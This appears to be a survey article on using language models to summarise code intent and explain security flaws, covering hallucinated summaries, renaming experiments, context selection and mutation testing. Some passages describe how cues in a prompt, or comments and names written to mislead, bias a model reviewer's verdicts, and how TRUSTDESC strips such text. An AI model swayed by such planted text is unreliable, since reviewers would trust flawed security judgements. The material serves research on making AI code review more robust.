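# Using language models to explain what code is for, and catching wrong security explanations

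## What a code-intent summary is and how security reviewers use it

A code-intent summary is a plain-language statement of what a piece of code is for. Programmers have long written such statements by hand, as comments and documentation. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and code, now produce them on request, and security reviewers use them to navigate software they didn't write. However, a summary can be well written and still be false.

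Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, describe a small Java method called getJobID that they found while building a dataset of such errors. The method takes the name of a job and only returns the number -1. Granite-20B, an IBM model, produced a detailed summary in which the method connects to a database, tries to retrieve the job's ID by its name and stores the job's status in a variable. None of this is in the code. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the error to the method's name, saying the model described what a method called getJobID would normally do.

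### Intent and behaviour

The intent of code is what its author meant it to do, and its behaviour is what it does when it runs. Granite-20B's summary of getJobID may be quite close to the intent, but it is wrong about the behaviour. Programmers often write a method that returns a fixed value as a placeholder, and a lookup is a reasonable guess at what the author planned to put there. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining LLMs Ability to Summarize Code Through Mutation-Analysis*, describe this as a common failing, in which models confidently explain what the code appears to be for but miss the edge cases or small changes in logic that determine what it does.

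Researchers call an invented or mistaken detail of this kind a hallucination. Maharaj and colleagues call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" if the source doesn't support it but doesn't contradict it either. The database connection in the getJobID summary is extrinsic, since the method doesn't mention a database. A claim that the method returns the job's real ID would be intrinsic, since the code returns -1. A reviewer can refute an intrinsic hallucination by pointing to a line of code, but an extrinsic one may turn out to be true of another file that the model never received.

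Security review needs both intent and behaviour because many flaws are mismatches between the two. *VulInstruct* (2025) defines a potential vulnerability, roughly, as code behaviour that departs from what developers and security teams expect for the code to stay safe, and that creates a risk.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear mismatch between a comment and its code in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. A function called recvmsg_x passes incoming network messages to a program and tries to reuse the same data structure for each message. In a comment, the programmer wrote that the code should reuse the structure if it is large enough. The test below the comment is reversed, so the code reuses the structure when its capacity is less than or equal to what the message needs. The function can then write past the end of the structure's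 memory, and any ordinary program on the machine can trigger this. The flaw shipped with macOS 14.0 in September 2023, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. A summary based on the comment would have described the intent correctly but hidden the flaw.

In other cases, the code's behaviour looks harmless until the reader knows its purpose. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) describe a function in the web software PublicCMS that cancels a pending payment. It checks that the payment belongs to the right site and is still pending, and an accurate description of those checks would not reveal a problem. Only someone who knows that users should not be able to cancel each other's payments would see the flaw.

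Liu and Böhme's system, CREED, prompts a model to describe what a function does, infer what the developer assumed, and look for conditions under which that assumption fails. CREED found and correctly explained 39 of 50 recent flaws. When Liu and Böhme removed the step that describes what the code does, the count fell to 30, a larger drop than when they removed either of two other steps. They tested only one model on 50 functions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is fair evidence that an explicit description of the code helps the model find flaws.

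### Kinds of flaw and how tools find them

A publicly reported flaw in a particular product receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Bajaj and colleagues report 48,244 CVEs for 2025. The CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) list catalogues types of mistake rather than individual flaws. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command.

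Static analysis means reasoning about code without running it. Many static analysis tools search for known patterns, which works well for use-after-free bugs. In a use-after-free, a program frees a block of memory and later uses it again, when it may hold data that an attacker put there. A tool can search for a path through the program on which the code frees a pointer and then uses it without first reassigning it.

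Liu and Böhme judged that 21 of their 50 flaws fit no general pattern of this kind. One was in a login function that returned the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password, apparently to hide from outsiders who had an account. But the function ran an extra password calculation only when the user existed, so the longer response time could reveal that the account was real. A reviewer has to understand the purpose of the identical errors before the timing looks like a problem.

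### What reviewers use summaries for

The most basic use of a code-intent summary is to get to know unfamiliar code. Comments should serve this purpose, but Sun, Miao and colleagues (2024) note in *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* that good ones are often missing, outdated or attached to code they do not match. In security work, the summary may cover a whole project. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, a tool that scans code repositories, starts by building a "threat model", according to its help page. This describes where attackers could get in, which parts of the system trust each other, and where the sensitive data and important code paths are. Users can read and edit it. Being able to edit it is useful because the threat model guides the rest of the scan, which a mistake could misdirect.

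Reviewers also use summaries to check a change before it goes into the product. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an earlier version of the same tool, which compares each commit (a recorded change to the code) with the full repository and its threat model, then annotates the code with a step-by-step explanation for a human reviewer. In OpenAI's testing, around 1.2% of commits introduced bugs. Nearly all the changes a reviewer reads about are therefore harmless, and an explanation has to make clear which few do something their author didn't intend.

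A third use is explaining alerts from static security scanners, which flag operations that could be dangerous and raise many false alarms. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes "alert fatigue", in which developers who get thousands of warnings lose trust in the tools and often silence them. Whether an alert is real tends to depend on code some distance from the flagged operation, such as a check in the function that supplied the input. *VulnSAGE* (2026) combines a model with program analysis to find that code and judge the alert. The reviewer needs a security explanation, which states why the code is vulnerable or safe and names the cause and how someone could trigger it. The verdict is only the answer "vulnerable" or "safe". *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) documents that a verdict can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

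Reviewers sometimes have no source code to read. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* that most malicious programs circulate only in compiled form. Many commercial drivers do too. A decompiler turns the compiled program back into something like source code, usually without the original comments and often without meaningful names. A model can then suggest what each function is for. This approach can work, since Bajaj and colleagues found a reproducible use-after-free in a closed-source driver by giving a model access to a decompiler.

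Errors can enter in two places, however. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) warns that comments generated for decompiled code may be inaccurate and depend on how the model interprets the code. *SoK* (2026) adds that when a model also does the decompiling, the recovered code may be readable but subtly change what the original program did. A summary could then describe the recovered code accurately but be wrong about the original program.

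Finally, a model may write the vulnerability report that goes to the software's maintainers. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) reproduces a machine-written report to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to the report, a copy could overflow a buffer if the code did not properly check the length of the input. The code does check the length, just before the copy, and stops if the text will not fit. The report is courteous and cites the exact line, but a maintainer still has to open the file to learn that it is wrong. *Chai* (2026), a system for finding misuse of cryptography, automates report writing, but a person verifies each report before filing.

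In *A Vulnerability Code Intent Summary Dataset*, Huang, Sun and Qu (2025) ask a model for a functional description of each piece of code and a "security intent summary" that covers possible vulnerabilities and their severity. Their prompt includes a sample answer for the model to follow, but both parts of it have problems. The functional description gives sanitize_input as the source of the selected records, but that is the name of the function that cleans the user's text, and the query reads from a table called records. The security summary includes a warning that the query uses "string formatting" and may be open to SQL injection. This warning looks wrong because the code passes the user's text to the database separately from the command, which is the standard protection against SQL injection in common Python database libraries.

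### Detection, analysis and verification

Automated review usually has three stages. Detection picks out code that may contain a flaw. Analysis explains the suspected flaw, including its root cause (the operation and condition in the code that make it possible). Verification tests whether the explanation is correct, ideally with a proof of concept, which is an input or test that triggers the flaw when the code runs.

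Actual systems divide the work into more steps. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) uses six. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the system extracted 15,232 functions and kept the 390 that outside input can reach. A model then sorted these by exposure and left 49. For each remaining function, a model explains what the code does, where its input comes from and what risk may follow. Next, the model plays a remote attacker with only a browser and tries to build a working attack. In the last step, a model writes an exploit test for the findings that survive, and the system runs it in an isolated container.

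The consequences of an error depend on where it occurs. If the model invents a danger, the later steps will probably expose it. If it wrongly judges one of the 49 functions safe, the attacker simulation examines that function again, because Korda and Evron send every finding to that step, including "safe" ones. But if the model misreads a function during the earlier sorting and drops it, no later step examines it. The description of what code does therefore needs checking at the start of the process as well as at the end.

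A system's success at a task does not show whether it used its evidence faithfully, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers.

### Measuring detection, and scoring summaries by word overlap

Studies of detection often report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the system reports. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. In its test on 187 scanner alerts, *VulnSAGE* kept 85 of the 90 real defects and 8 of the 97 false alarms. Its precision was 85/93, or 0.91, its recall was 85/90, or 0.94, and its F1 was 0.93.

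These figures need a list of right answers, which doesn't exist for summaries. Researchers long used the developer's own comment as a reference instead, and counted the words it shared with the generated summary. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is based on the share of the summary's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the summary is too short. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that series by the length of the summary gives a precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives a recall. ROUGE-L then combines the two, using the same formula as F1 when they have equal weights.

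Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?*, show how a correct summary can score poorly. Their example is a function that multiplies a price by 0.9 for members and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The reference comment ends "Members receive a 10% discount, while non-members pay the regular price." ChatGPT's summary correctly mentions "a 10% discount for members" and the standard price for everyone else. The longest series of words it shares with the reference is only five words, and its ROUGE-L score works out at 0.31. Changing "10%" to "90%" in the reference makes it false, but the altered version still scores 0.94.

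Neither measure compares the summary with the code, which is a more basic problem than how they handle wording. A summary that matches a developer's comment agrees, at best, with what the developer intended the code to do. A summary that copied the comment in recvmsg_x word for word would get a perfect ROUGE-L score and miss the overflow.

Some researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output and can read the code while grading. Sun and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human ratings and found that GPT-4's grades came closest overall. Wu and colleagues also report close agreement with human raters, but two of their four criteria were fluency and relevance, and a false summary can score well on both. Most studies still rely on word overlap, according to a systematic review by Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*.

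## Choosing what the model reads

A model can only describe the text it receives, so a review starts with choosing what to send. The part of a program sent to the model is called a code slice, for example one function and the functions it calls. A slice contains names and often comments, which help human readers but don't change how the program runs. Review tools may add information about a change, such as its author or the result of an earlier check. Most of the program is usually left out, because a whole codebase is expensive to process and much of it is irrelevant. All of these choices affect the summary or security explanation the model returns, and researchers have measured several of the effects by changing one thing at a time.

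### Names and comments

A program normally runs the same way whatever names programmers give its classes, functions and variables. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how far models depend on these names. They changed only the names in working programs and asked models to summarise the original and renamed versions.

One of the programs was a Python version of Minesweeper. When the code had its original names, such as MinesweeperGame and check_won, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised the game and described how it is set up, played and won. After the renaming, it described the code line by line, as updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, and did not name the game.

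Le and colleagues used four renaming schemes. One replaced every name with a neutral placeholder such as class1 or var2. Another used strings of look-alike characters. A cross-domain scheme borrowed words from an unrelated field such as medicine, so a variable might become adrenaline_fd. The misleading scheme used plainly wrong names, such as compute_max for a function that adds numbers.

Le and colleagues tested four models on two sets of Python code. ClassEval contains classes like those in ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming competition problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries, and Le and colleagues converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Each cell below gives the score with the original names, then with changed names.

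| What the models summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Competition code | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Scores for whole classes fell by 11 to 29 points. On competition code, three models lost 3 to 6 points and one gained slightly. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how people write the two kinds of code. The median variable name is about eight characters long in the ClassEval programs and about two in the competition code, where the purpose tends to be clear from the algorithm itself. One short competition function compares each character in a string with its counterpart at the other end and sets both to the smaller one. Models summarised it as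 making a palindrome, whatever its variables were called.

The drop from 87.3 to 58.7 is good evidence that GPT-4o often missed the purpose of the code, but weaker evidence that its summaries became false. The grades measured how well a summary matched a reference description, so an accurate line-by-line account could still score badly. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, and on the original code it scored its own method summaries about ten points higher than the other models'. Some of that gap could be favouritism, although favouritism would not explain why its own class scores fell the most after the renaming. The scores are also averages over the four schemes, so they don't separate the effect of missing names from the effect of wrong ones.

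Le and colleagues also asked models to predict what a piece of code would output. Names should not matter for this task, yet most scores fell when the names were changed. On 37 complex classes, DeepSeek V3 gave the right output 90.0% of the time with the original names, 88.8% with misleading names and 69.3% with look-alike names. The drop with look-alike names may be larger partly because long strings of near-identical characters are hard to tell apart.

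Memorization seems to explain some of the fall as well. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs for which the correct output differed from the one in the published dataset. With the original names, GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 competition programs. The number fell to 5 with look-alike names and to 2 with misleading ones. Familiar names apparently helped the model recall a program from its training data instead of working out what the given program would do. This is worrying for security review, because a flaw can be a small change to otherwise familiar code.

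Names convey much of the author's intent, and a model without them may fail to recognise what a class is for. But a model can also rely on names instead of the code, as when Granite-20B described a database lookup in getJobID, a method that only returns -1. Comments can help or mislead in the same way, and an outdated one can produce a false summary. Le and colleagues' results suggest that removing names matters little for a self-contained algorithm but a lot for a class whose purpose comes from its setting, such as a game or a payment system.

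### Decompiled and obfuscated code

With compiled programs, the reviewer often cannot choose whether the model reads the original names, because they are already gone. Compilation can permanently discard names, types and design intent, as *SoK* explains, and a decompiler cannot recover information that is no longer in the file.

Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, show what is lost when names are removed, using a function called AES_cbc_encrypt. In the source code, its name and comment make clear that it encrypts or decrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. Its parameters have names such as key and enc, and it calls one of two functions whose names end in "encrypt" and "decrypt". Software makers often strip such names from the compiled file to make it smaller and harder to study. After stripping and decompilation, the function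 becomes sub_0BA040 and its parameters become a1 to a6. If a6 is not zero, the function passes the other five values to sub_1B6E10, and otherwise to sub_1B6F50.

That last sentence accurately describes the behaviour, but it is almost no use to a reviewer. To learn that the function involves encryption, a model must read the functions it calls, which have also lost their names, or guess from general patterns. There is little research on how well models do this. Of the 246 papers on AI and compiled programs that *SoK* reviews, only six are mainly about summarising code, compared with 41 about detecting malware.

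Other developers remove names deliberately. Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing what it does, often by replacing names with meaningless ones. A model can try to restore meaningful names before anyone summarises the code. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on 51 recent Java projects that they had obfuscated with three tools. They gave each of three models a list of the meaningless names in a method and asked for better ones.

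Overall, the models recovered the exact original name at most 16.42% of the time. Names of fields, which are the variables that belong to a class, were the easiest, at up to 32.93%. The models did far better than four older techniques, which averaged 1.86%. Exact recovery is a strict measure. In one example, a model proposed getResource where the original was getURL, and either name would probably serve a reader equally well. Queyrut and colleagues chose the three open-weight models partly because they were practical to run, so the strongest current models may do better.

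Even a good replacement name is a hypothesis about what the code is for. If a later prompt doesn't mark which names a model proposed, the guess looks the same as a name the programmer chose, and the next summary may repeat it as fact. A wrong name can also persist even when the model has apparently understood the code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small case study, found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in readable code but kept them when restoring obfuscated code, even though its own comments usually described the operation correctly.

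### Information about the change

Review tools give models text from outside the program as well as the names and comments in it. For example, PR-Agent, an automated reviewer, puts a change's title, description and branch name in the same prompt as the code. Other tools add the results of earlier scans.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how much such text alters a verdict when the code stays the same. They used 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++, each with a harmless counterpart, and 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python. Eight models judged each one, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the wording before the code varied, and each kind of wording had a reassuring and an alarming version:

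- **Task framing.** One pair of prompts mentioned either the benefit of recognising safe code or the damage from missing a flaw, followed by the same instruction. Another pair asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations of them.
- **An earlier verdict.** The prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, or that the code had passed or not passed its checks.
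- **The author's reputation.** The prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, or else to a contributor with a long record of efficient code or a newcomer with a poor one.

The main measure is the gap in recall between the two versions, divided by the model's recall with a neutral prompt. On average it was 33.2% for task framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These percentages are relative, so if a model finds 60 of 100 flaws with a neutral prompt, a gap of 33.2% means it finds about 20 more flaws with one wording than with the other.

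Task framing had the most consistent effect, and all eight models found fewer flaws with the reassuring version. A sentence about keeping the development process running smoothly lowered recall on the C and C++ code by about 25 points compared with the neutral prompt. The alarming counterpart, about the damage a missed flaw could cause, made almost no difference, perhaps because models already associate security review with that risk. With the other pair of prompts, the alarming version, which asked for violations, raised recall by about 16 points, and the reassuring version, which asked for verification, lowered it by less than 4. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and looking for violations are different tasks, so the 33.2% figure partly reflects a difference in what the prompts asked for.

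The other cues did not always have the expected effect. GPT 5.2 found fewer flaws when the prompt included a claim that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. The author's reputation changed which flaws Claude Sonnet 4.6 found but barely changed its average performance. It found 12 of the C and C++ flaws only with the junior developer named in the prompt, and another 15 only with the senior engineer named.

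The wording changed how readily the models called code vulnerable but did little for their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. Some of the information in it may be relevant, since a human reviewer might sensibly look harder at a newcomer's code or at code that has failed a check. If the models were doing that, they should have found more flaws without raising many more false alarms. Instead, false alarms rose by 0.99 points for each point of recall gained. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in a test where half the functions were vulnerable, about what guessing would achieve.

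The explanations support the same conclusion. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 missed a flaw under both the neutral prompt and the one about the junior developer, but correctly called the code vulnerable when the prompt named the senior engineer. Shahriar and colleagues read its reasons for these nine answers and found that it named the real flaw in two, was partly right in another two and was clearly wrong in five. In one of the wrong cases, the code assumed that every attribute in a saved file had a unique name, and the program would crash if two names matched. GPT 5.2 had previously called this code safe, but now called it vulnerable because of a "potential dangling pointer" (a pointer to memory that is no longer valid). The code had no such pointer.

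The size of these effects may differ in real tools. Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, which they admit may have restricted the models' reasoning, and a model with more room might have relied less on the cues. But the effects were largest for flaws that require following a program's state, such as use-after-free, which are the ones a reviewer most needs help with. The author's reputation shifted recall by 17 points on average for these flaws, compared with under 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

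Much of this is easy to avoid. A tool can word its request for a judgement neutrally and leave out the author and any earlier verdict. A scanner alert is harder to handle because it is itself an earlier verdict, yet the prompt has to identify the operation the scanner flagged. The prompt could present the alert as an open question, although Shahriar and colleagues did not test that wording. The title and description of a change are also hard to leave out, because they may be the only record of what the author meant to do, and a reviewer needs that record to notice that the code does something else.

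### Code outside the slice

Missing code causes a different kind of error. When a verdict depends on a function that is not in the slice, the model can either report that it lacks the information or assume what the function does.

Models often fill gaps in the supplied code with assumptions. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, two security experts read explanations that four recent models wrote for 64 pairs of functions, each with one version containing a use-after-free and one repaired version. Depending on the model, between 19% and 34% of the answers contained claims about unseen functions or project conventions that the experts could not verify from the code supplied. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, judged the Linux kernel function disk_seqf_stop safe on the grounds that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. It presented this as an accepted convention, but nothing in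 the slice could confirm or refute it.

Resource leaks show how such gaps can affect a verdict. A resource leak (CWE-772) occurs when a program opens a resource, such as a file or a network connection, and never releases it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* reports results for six models on 80 pairs of leaking and repaired functions. The models flagged 75% of the real leaks, their best recall for any of the five types of flaw in the study. They also flagged 73% of the safe functions, so they could hardly tell leaking code from safe code, even though recall alone would suggest that they were good at finding leaks. On an equal mix of the two, only about 51% of their warnings would be real.

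A resource leak is hard to judge from a slice because the flaw is a missing release. To rule out a leak, a reviewer has to follow every path out of the function, including paths that continue in the calling code, and check that each one releases the resource. A function that correctly leaves the release to its caller can look the same as one that leaks. By contrast, a null-pointer error, in which code uses a pointer that doesn't point to anything, is often visible within a single function.

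The explanations were worse for leaks too. An automated check found that the models misdescribed changes to the resource, such as its release, in 58.2% of leak cases, compared with 38.6% of null-pointer cases. Some of the operations they described were hallucinated. One explanation relied on a call, `nullify(image)`, that did not exist in the source.

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing code. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for about 5,000 known flaws in *Beyond True or False*. Their sources mostly provided only the vulnerable functions, so they downloaded the full source code of all 805 projects and used program analysis tools to collect the code surrounding each function.

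Lu and colleagues first gathered the functions that the vulnerable function calls, and followed its callers up three levels. This can show where an input comes from and whether anything checks it on the way. C programmers often give a data type a second name, and a function that uses only that name doesn't show what the type contains. They therefore traced each such name back to the original definition, which can reveal, for example, the size of a buffer inside a structure. They also collected the global variables that the relevant functions read or change, since one function may depend on a value set by a distant one. Finally, they recorded the libraries that the code imports.

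A model given a slice built this way can check many claims that it would otherwise have to assume, but it may not do so, and models given this context still often named the wrong cause. Lu and colleagues also dropped samples longer than 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so their data provides less evidence about flaws in very long code.

### When more code helps

Adding code can also make results worse. Queyrut and colleagues tested this in another part of their study, where the models had to identify the names in a method that an obfuscation tool had replaced. They started with the method alone, then added the outline of its class, the full class, and the methods that directly call it or that it calls.

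DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored an F1 between 81% and 86%, depending on the obfuscation tool, when given only the method. Adding the full class lowered its F1 by 16 to 20 points. OLMo 3.1, however, improved when it received the outline of the class. Queyrut and colleagues suspect that irrelevant code interfered with the task, but did not establish the cause.

The models did best when they could choose which extra code to read. Each model read the method and could look up one or two names, for example to find where the program defines a method or what calls it. It received at most 700 tokens of code in return. Both models did better this way than when given the whole class. DeepSeek's F1 rose to between 87% and 92%. Qwen3-30B's rose to between 81% and 87%, from at most 39% in the settings with a fixed choice of context, including an automatic search of the whole project.

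Spotting replaced names is a narrower task than explaining a flaw, so the best amount of code to provide may differ between the two. In Queyrut and colleagues' results, the full class generally helped models propose better names but made DeepSeek worse at spotting the replaced ones. For a security explanation, it is probably most useful to ask which fact is missing. In the disk_seqf_stop example, the missing fact was how the kernel calls the function, and a few lines from the caller could have been enough to show this.

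### Cleaning the slice before summarising it

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with irrelevant code and misleading text together. It writes descriptions of tools, which are small programs that an AI agent can call, for example to search for papers or edit a spreadsheet. The agent chooses a tool by reading its description and never sees the code. Developers normally write these descriptions, and some leave out important details or exaggerate. TRUSTDESC ignores the developer's description and derives a new one from the code.

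The system starts by building a slice, which is the code that a tool can reach. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows the calls from there. A language model then examines each function together with the places that call it and removes branches that the tool can never reach. For instance, one tool for finding papers on arXiv shares a search function with other tools. The function can filter results by year, but the arXiv tool never passes it a year. A model that read all of the shared code might wrongly describe the tool as able to filter by year.

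Claude 4.5 Sonnet made this kind of mistake with another tool, which creates charts in a spreadsheet. It described options for customising the chart's style that were in the code but that no caller used. Once the system had removed the unused branches, even a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, described the tool correctly. Extra code can therefore make a summary false even when all of it is real. However, a language model decides what to cut, and a wrong cut would hide something that the tool can do.

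Next, TRUSTDESC removes all comments, shortens names to 20 characters and uses a second model to remove promotional words such as "best". Ye and colleagues take these precautions because the text in a program may have been written to mislead a reviewer. Shortening names instead of removing them is a compromise between the two sides of the dilemma in Le and colleagues' study. The model still gets the hint about purpose that a short, ordinary name provides.

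This cleaning would leave an ordinary but misleading method name like getJobID unchanged, and the model might again describe a database lookup. TRUSTDESC's last step could catch that error. It splits the description into separate claims, has an agent carry out a task to test each one, and uses a language model to judge the results. In one case, the system first described a spreadsheet tool as adding any missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

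Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools on 208 tasks, half drawn from the developers' descriptions and half from TRUSTDESC's. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the developers' descriptions and 87.7% with TRUSTDESC's, averaged over the four models that wrote them. This is a modest improvement of seven or eight tasks. More notably, the agent lost almost nothing without the developers' descriptions, since at most two tasks succeeded only with them. The new descriptions also cost little, at about 1.3 cents per tool with the cheapest commercial model, which took about 26 seconds, and about 11 cents with the most expensive.

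These figures show that the descriptions were good enough for an agent to use the tools, but security review requires more. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues made worse versions of 12 tools and let an agent choose between each original and its worse version, using TRUSTDESC's descriptions of both. The agent chose the worse version 18.8% of the time when one feature had been disabled, but 41.6% of the time when the security checks had been removed, not far below the 50% expected from chance. The descriptions may have failed to convey that the checks were missing, or the agent may have given this little weight. With the checks removed, the agent chose the worse version least often when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the descriptions (32.5%), compared with 44% or more for each of the other three models.

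TRUSTDESC did better at reporting a check that was present. The spreadsheet tool refuses certain unsafe formulas, and the new description included this restriction, which the developers had not documented. With the old description, the agent would try such a formula, get an error and then write the same formula with a different tool that had no check. A missing check, like the missing release in a resource leak, leaves nothing in the code for a summary to describe, so a security reviewer would have to ask about it specifically.

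The cleaning also discards information that a reviewer might want. TRUSTDESC drops any claim that an agent cannot test by running the tool, including claims about internal details. Those details matter little to an agent choosing a tool, but a reviewer may care about how a program stores a password. Removing every comment can also remove evidence of a bug. In Apple's recvmsg_x, the programmer's comment was right, but the code below it reversed a size test. A summary written without the comment could have described the reversed test accurately, but it would have lost the clearest sign that the test was a mistake.

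## Asking for purpose and actual behaviour separately

To spot the bug in recvmsg_x, a reviewer has to know what the programmer wanted the test to do and what the reversed test does. The question "what does this do?" covers both at once. A model can answer it by recognising a familiar algorithm and describing how that algorithm normally works, even if someone has changed a detail.

Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, traced errors of this kind in OpenAI's o4-mini. They gave it pairs of programs that people had written for programming competitions and asked whether both would always give the same output. They read its reasoning for 72 pairs that it kept getting wrong. The dataset was at fault in 17 of these, which left 55 real errors. In 11 of those, the model identified that the two programs took a similar approach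 and stopped before comparing what they do. In another 21, it identified the general purpose but got a detail of the execution wrong. In one such pair, both programs searched for prime factors, but only one divided the number by each factor it found, which can expose further factors. o4-mini described the approach correctly but missed this difference.

### Changing the code to test the summary

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries have the same weakness. They asked GPT-4 to explain a program "in plain English", made a small change that altered the program's behaviour (a mutation), and asked again in a new session with the same prompt. A person then compared the two explanations, and the model passed if the comparison revealed the change. Some mutations removed, repeated or moved a line,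 and others altered a constant or swapped an operator, such as "equal" for "not equal".

One of the programs used a heap, which here is a list arranged so that the smallest item always comes first. Its method `get_min` returns nothing if the heap is empty and otherwise returns `self.heap[0]`, the first item. Khatib and colleagues changed the 0 to -1, which in Python means the last item. For the heap [2, 5, 3, 9, 6], the original returns 2 and the changed version returns 6. GPT-4 summarised both as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap." For the changed version, this is a good guess at the purpose but wrong about the behaviour. It is true only when the heap has a single item or the last item equals the smallest, so a quick test with one item would not expose the error.

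The first experiment used 12 Python programs and 324 mutations, split evenly between four levels of complexity. The most complex programs were multithreaded, meaning they run several sequences of instructions at once.

| Type of program | Mutations that showed in GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multithreaded | 17.3% |

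Length probably accounts for part of this fall. The median program was 60 lines long when the mutation showed and 116 lines when it did not. Neither the type of mutation nor its position in the program had a statistically significant effect. The judging seems reliable, since two people classified all 324 cases independently and agreed on 96.6% of them. But each level contained only three programs, so one unusual program could have noticeably shifted the figure for its level.

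GPT-4 had also written most of the code in these programs, which may have made them easier for it to summarise. Khatib and colleagues therefore made three mutations to each of 50 programs written by people, and GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of the changes. Most of these programs consist of a single function, so it is fairer to compare this result with the 76.5% for single-function programs in the first experiment than with that experiment's 38.9% average. By that comparison, GPT-4 did considerably worse on functions written by people than on ones it had largely written itself.

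### False statements and omissions

A summary could fail this test by being false. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, splits a list only if the list has more than one item. After Khatib and colleagues changed "greater than 1" to "less than 1" in the code's length check, GPT-4 still described a check for a length greater than 1. In a shop program, they made a function print the contents of each customer's cart instead of the customer's balance, but left the label "Wallet:" in place. GPT-4 still described a list of wallet balances.

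A summary could also fail by leaving out the changed part of the code. In one program, the function find looks up which group an item belongs to and returns the group's representative. Khatib and colleagues deleted the returned value, which breaks the code that depends on it. GPT-4's summaries of the two versions explained how the function searches, but neither mentioned what it returns.

A summary may omit something simply because it is short, and a reviewer could fix that by asking for more detail. A false statement can persuade the reviewer not to look at the code at all, and asking for more detail may only add more false statements. Khatib and colleagues do not give separate totals for omissions and false statements, so the 17.3% for multithreaded programs does not mean that the other 82.7% of summaries were false.

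A summary could also pass the test without being useful. In another version of merge sort, the code splits a list only if it has more than two items, so it never sorts a list of exactly two. GPT-4 accurately reported the new threshold, which counted as a pass. The judge could see the change by comparing two summaries, but a reviewer usually has only one, and would have to know how merge sort should work to realise that it describes a bug.

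### Results for newer models

On the same 150 mutations of human-written programs, GPT-5.2 scored 85.3%. It missed 12 changes to statements, 6 to operators and 4 to values. In more than 48% of the cases it caught, it also described the change as an error, using words such as "bug" or "should be". The score is a large improvement, but Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the classes and multithreaded programs that GPT-4 found hardest. They tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on only one sample from each level of complexity, and it failed in the same ways as GPT-4.

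Newer models do well when asked directly whether code's behaviour has changed. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests them on refactorings, which are edits meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Of 41 refactorings that did alter behaviour, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 40 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 38. This is probably easier than summarising, because a request for a summary doesn't hint that anything is wrong. Newer models still struggle with harder code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both failed on 24 of the 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong in the study by Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, although some of those pairs may be mislabelled.

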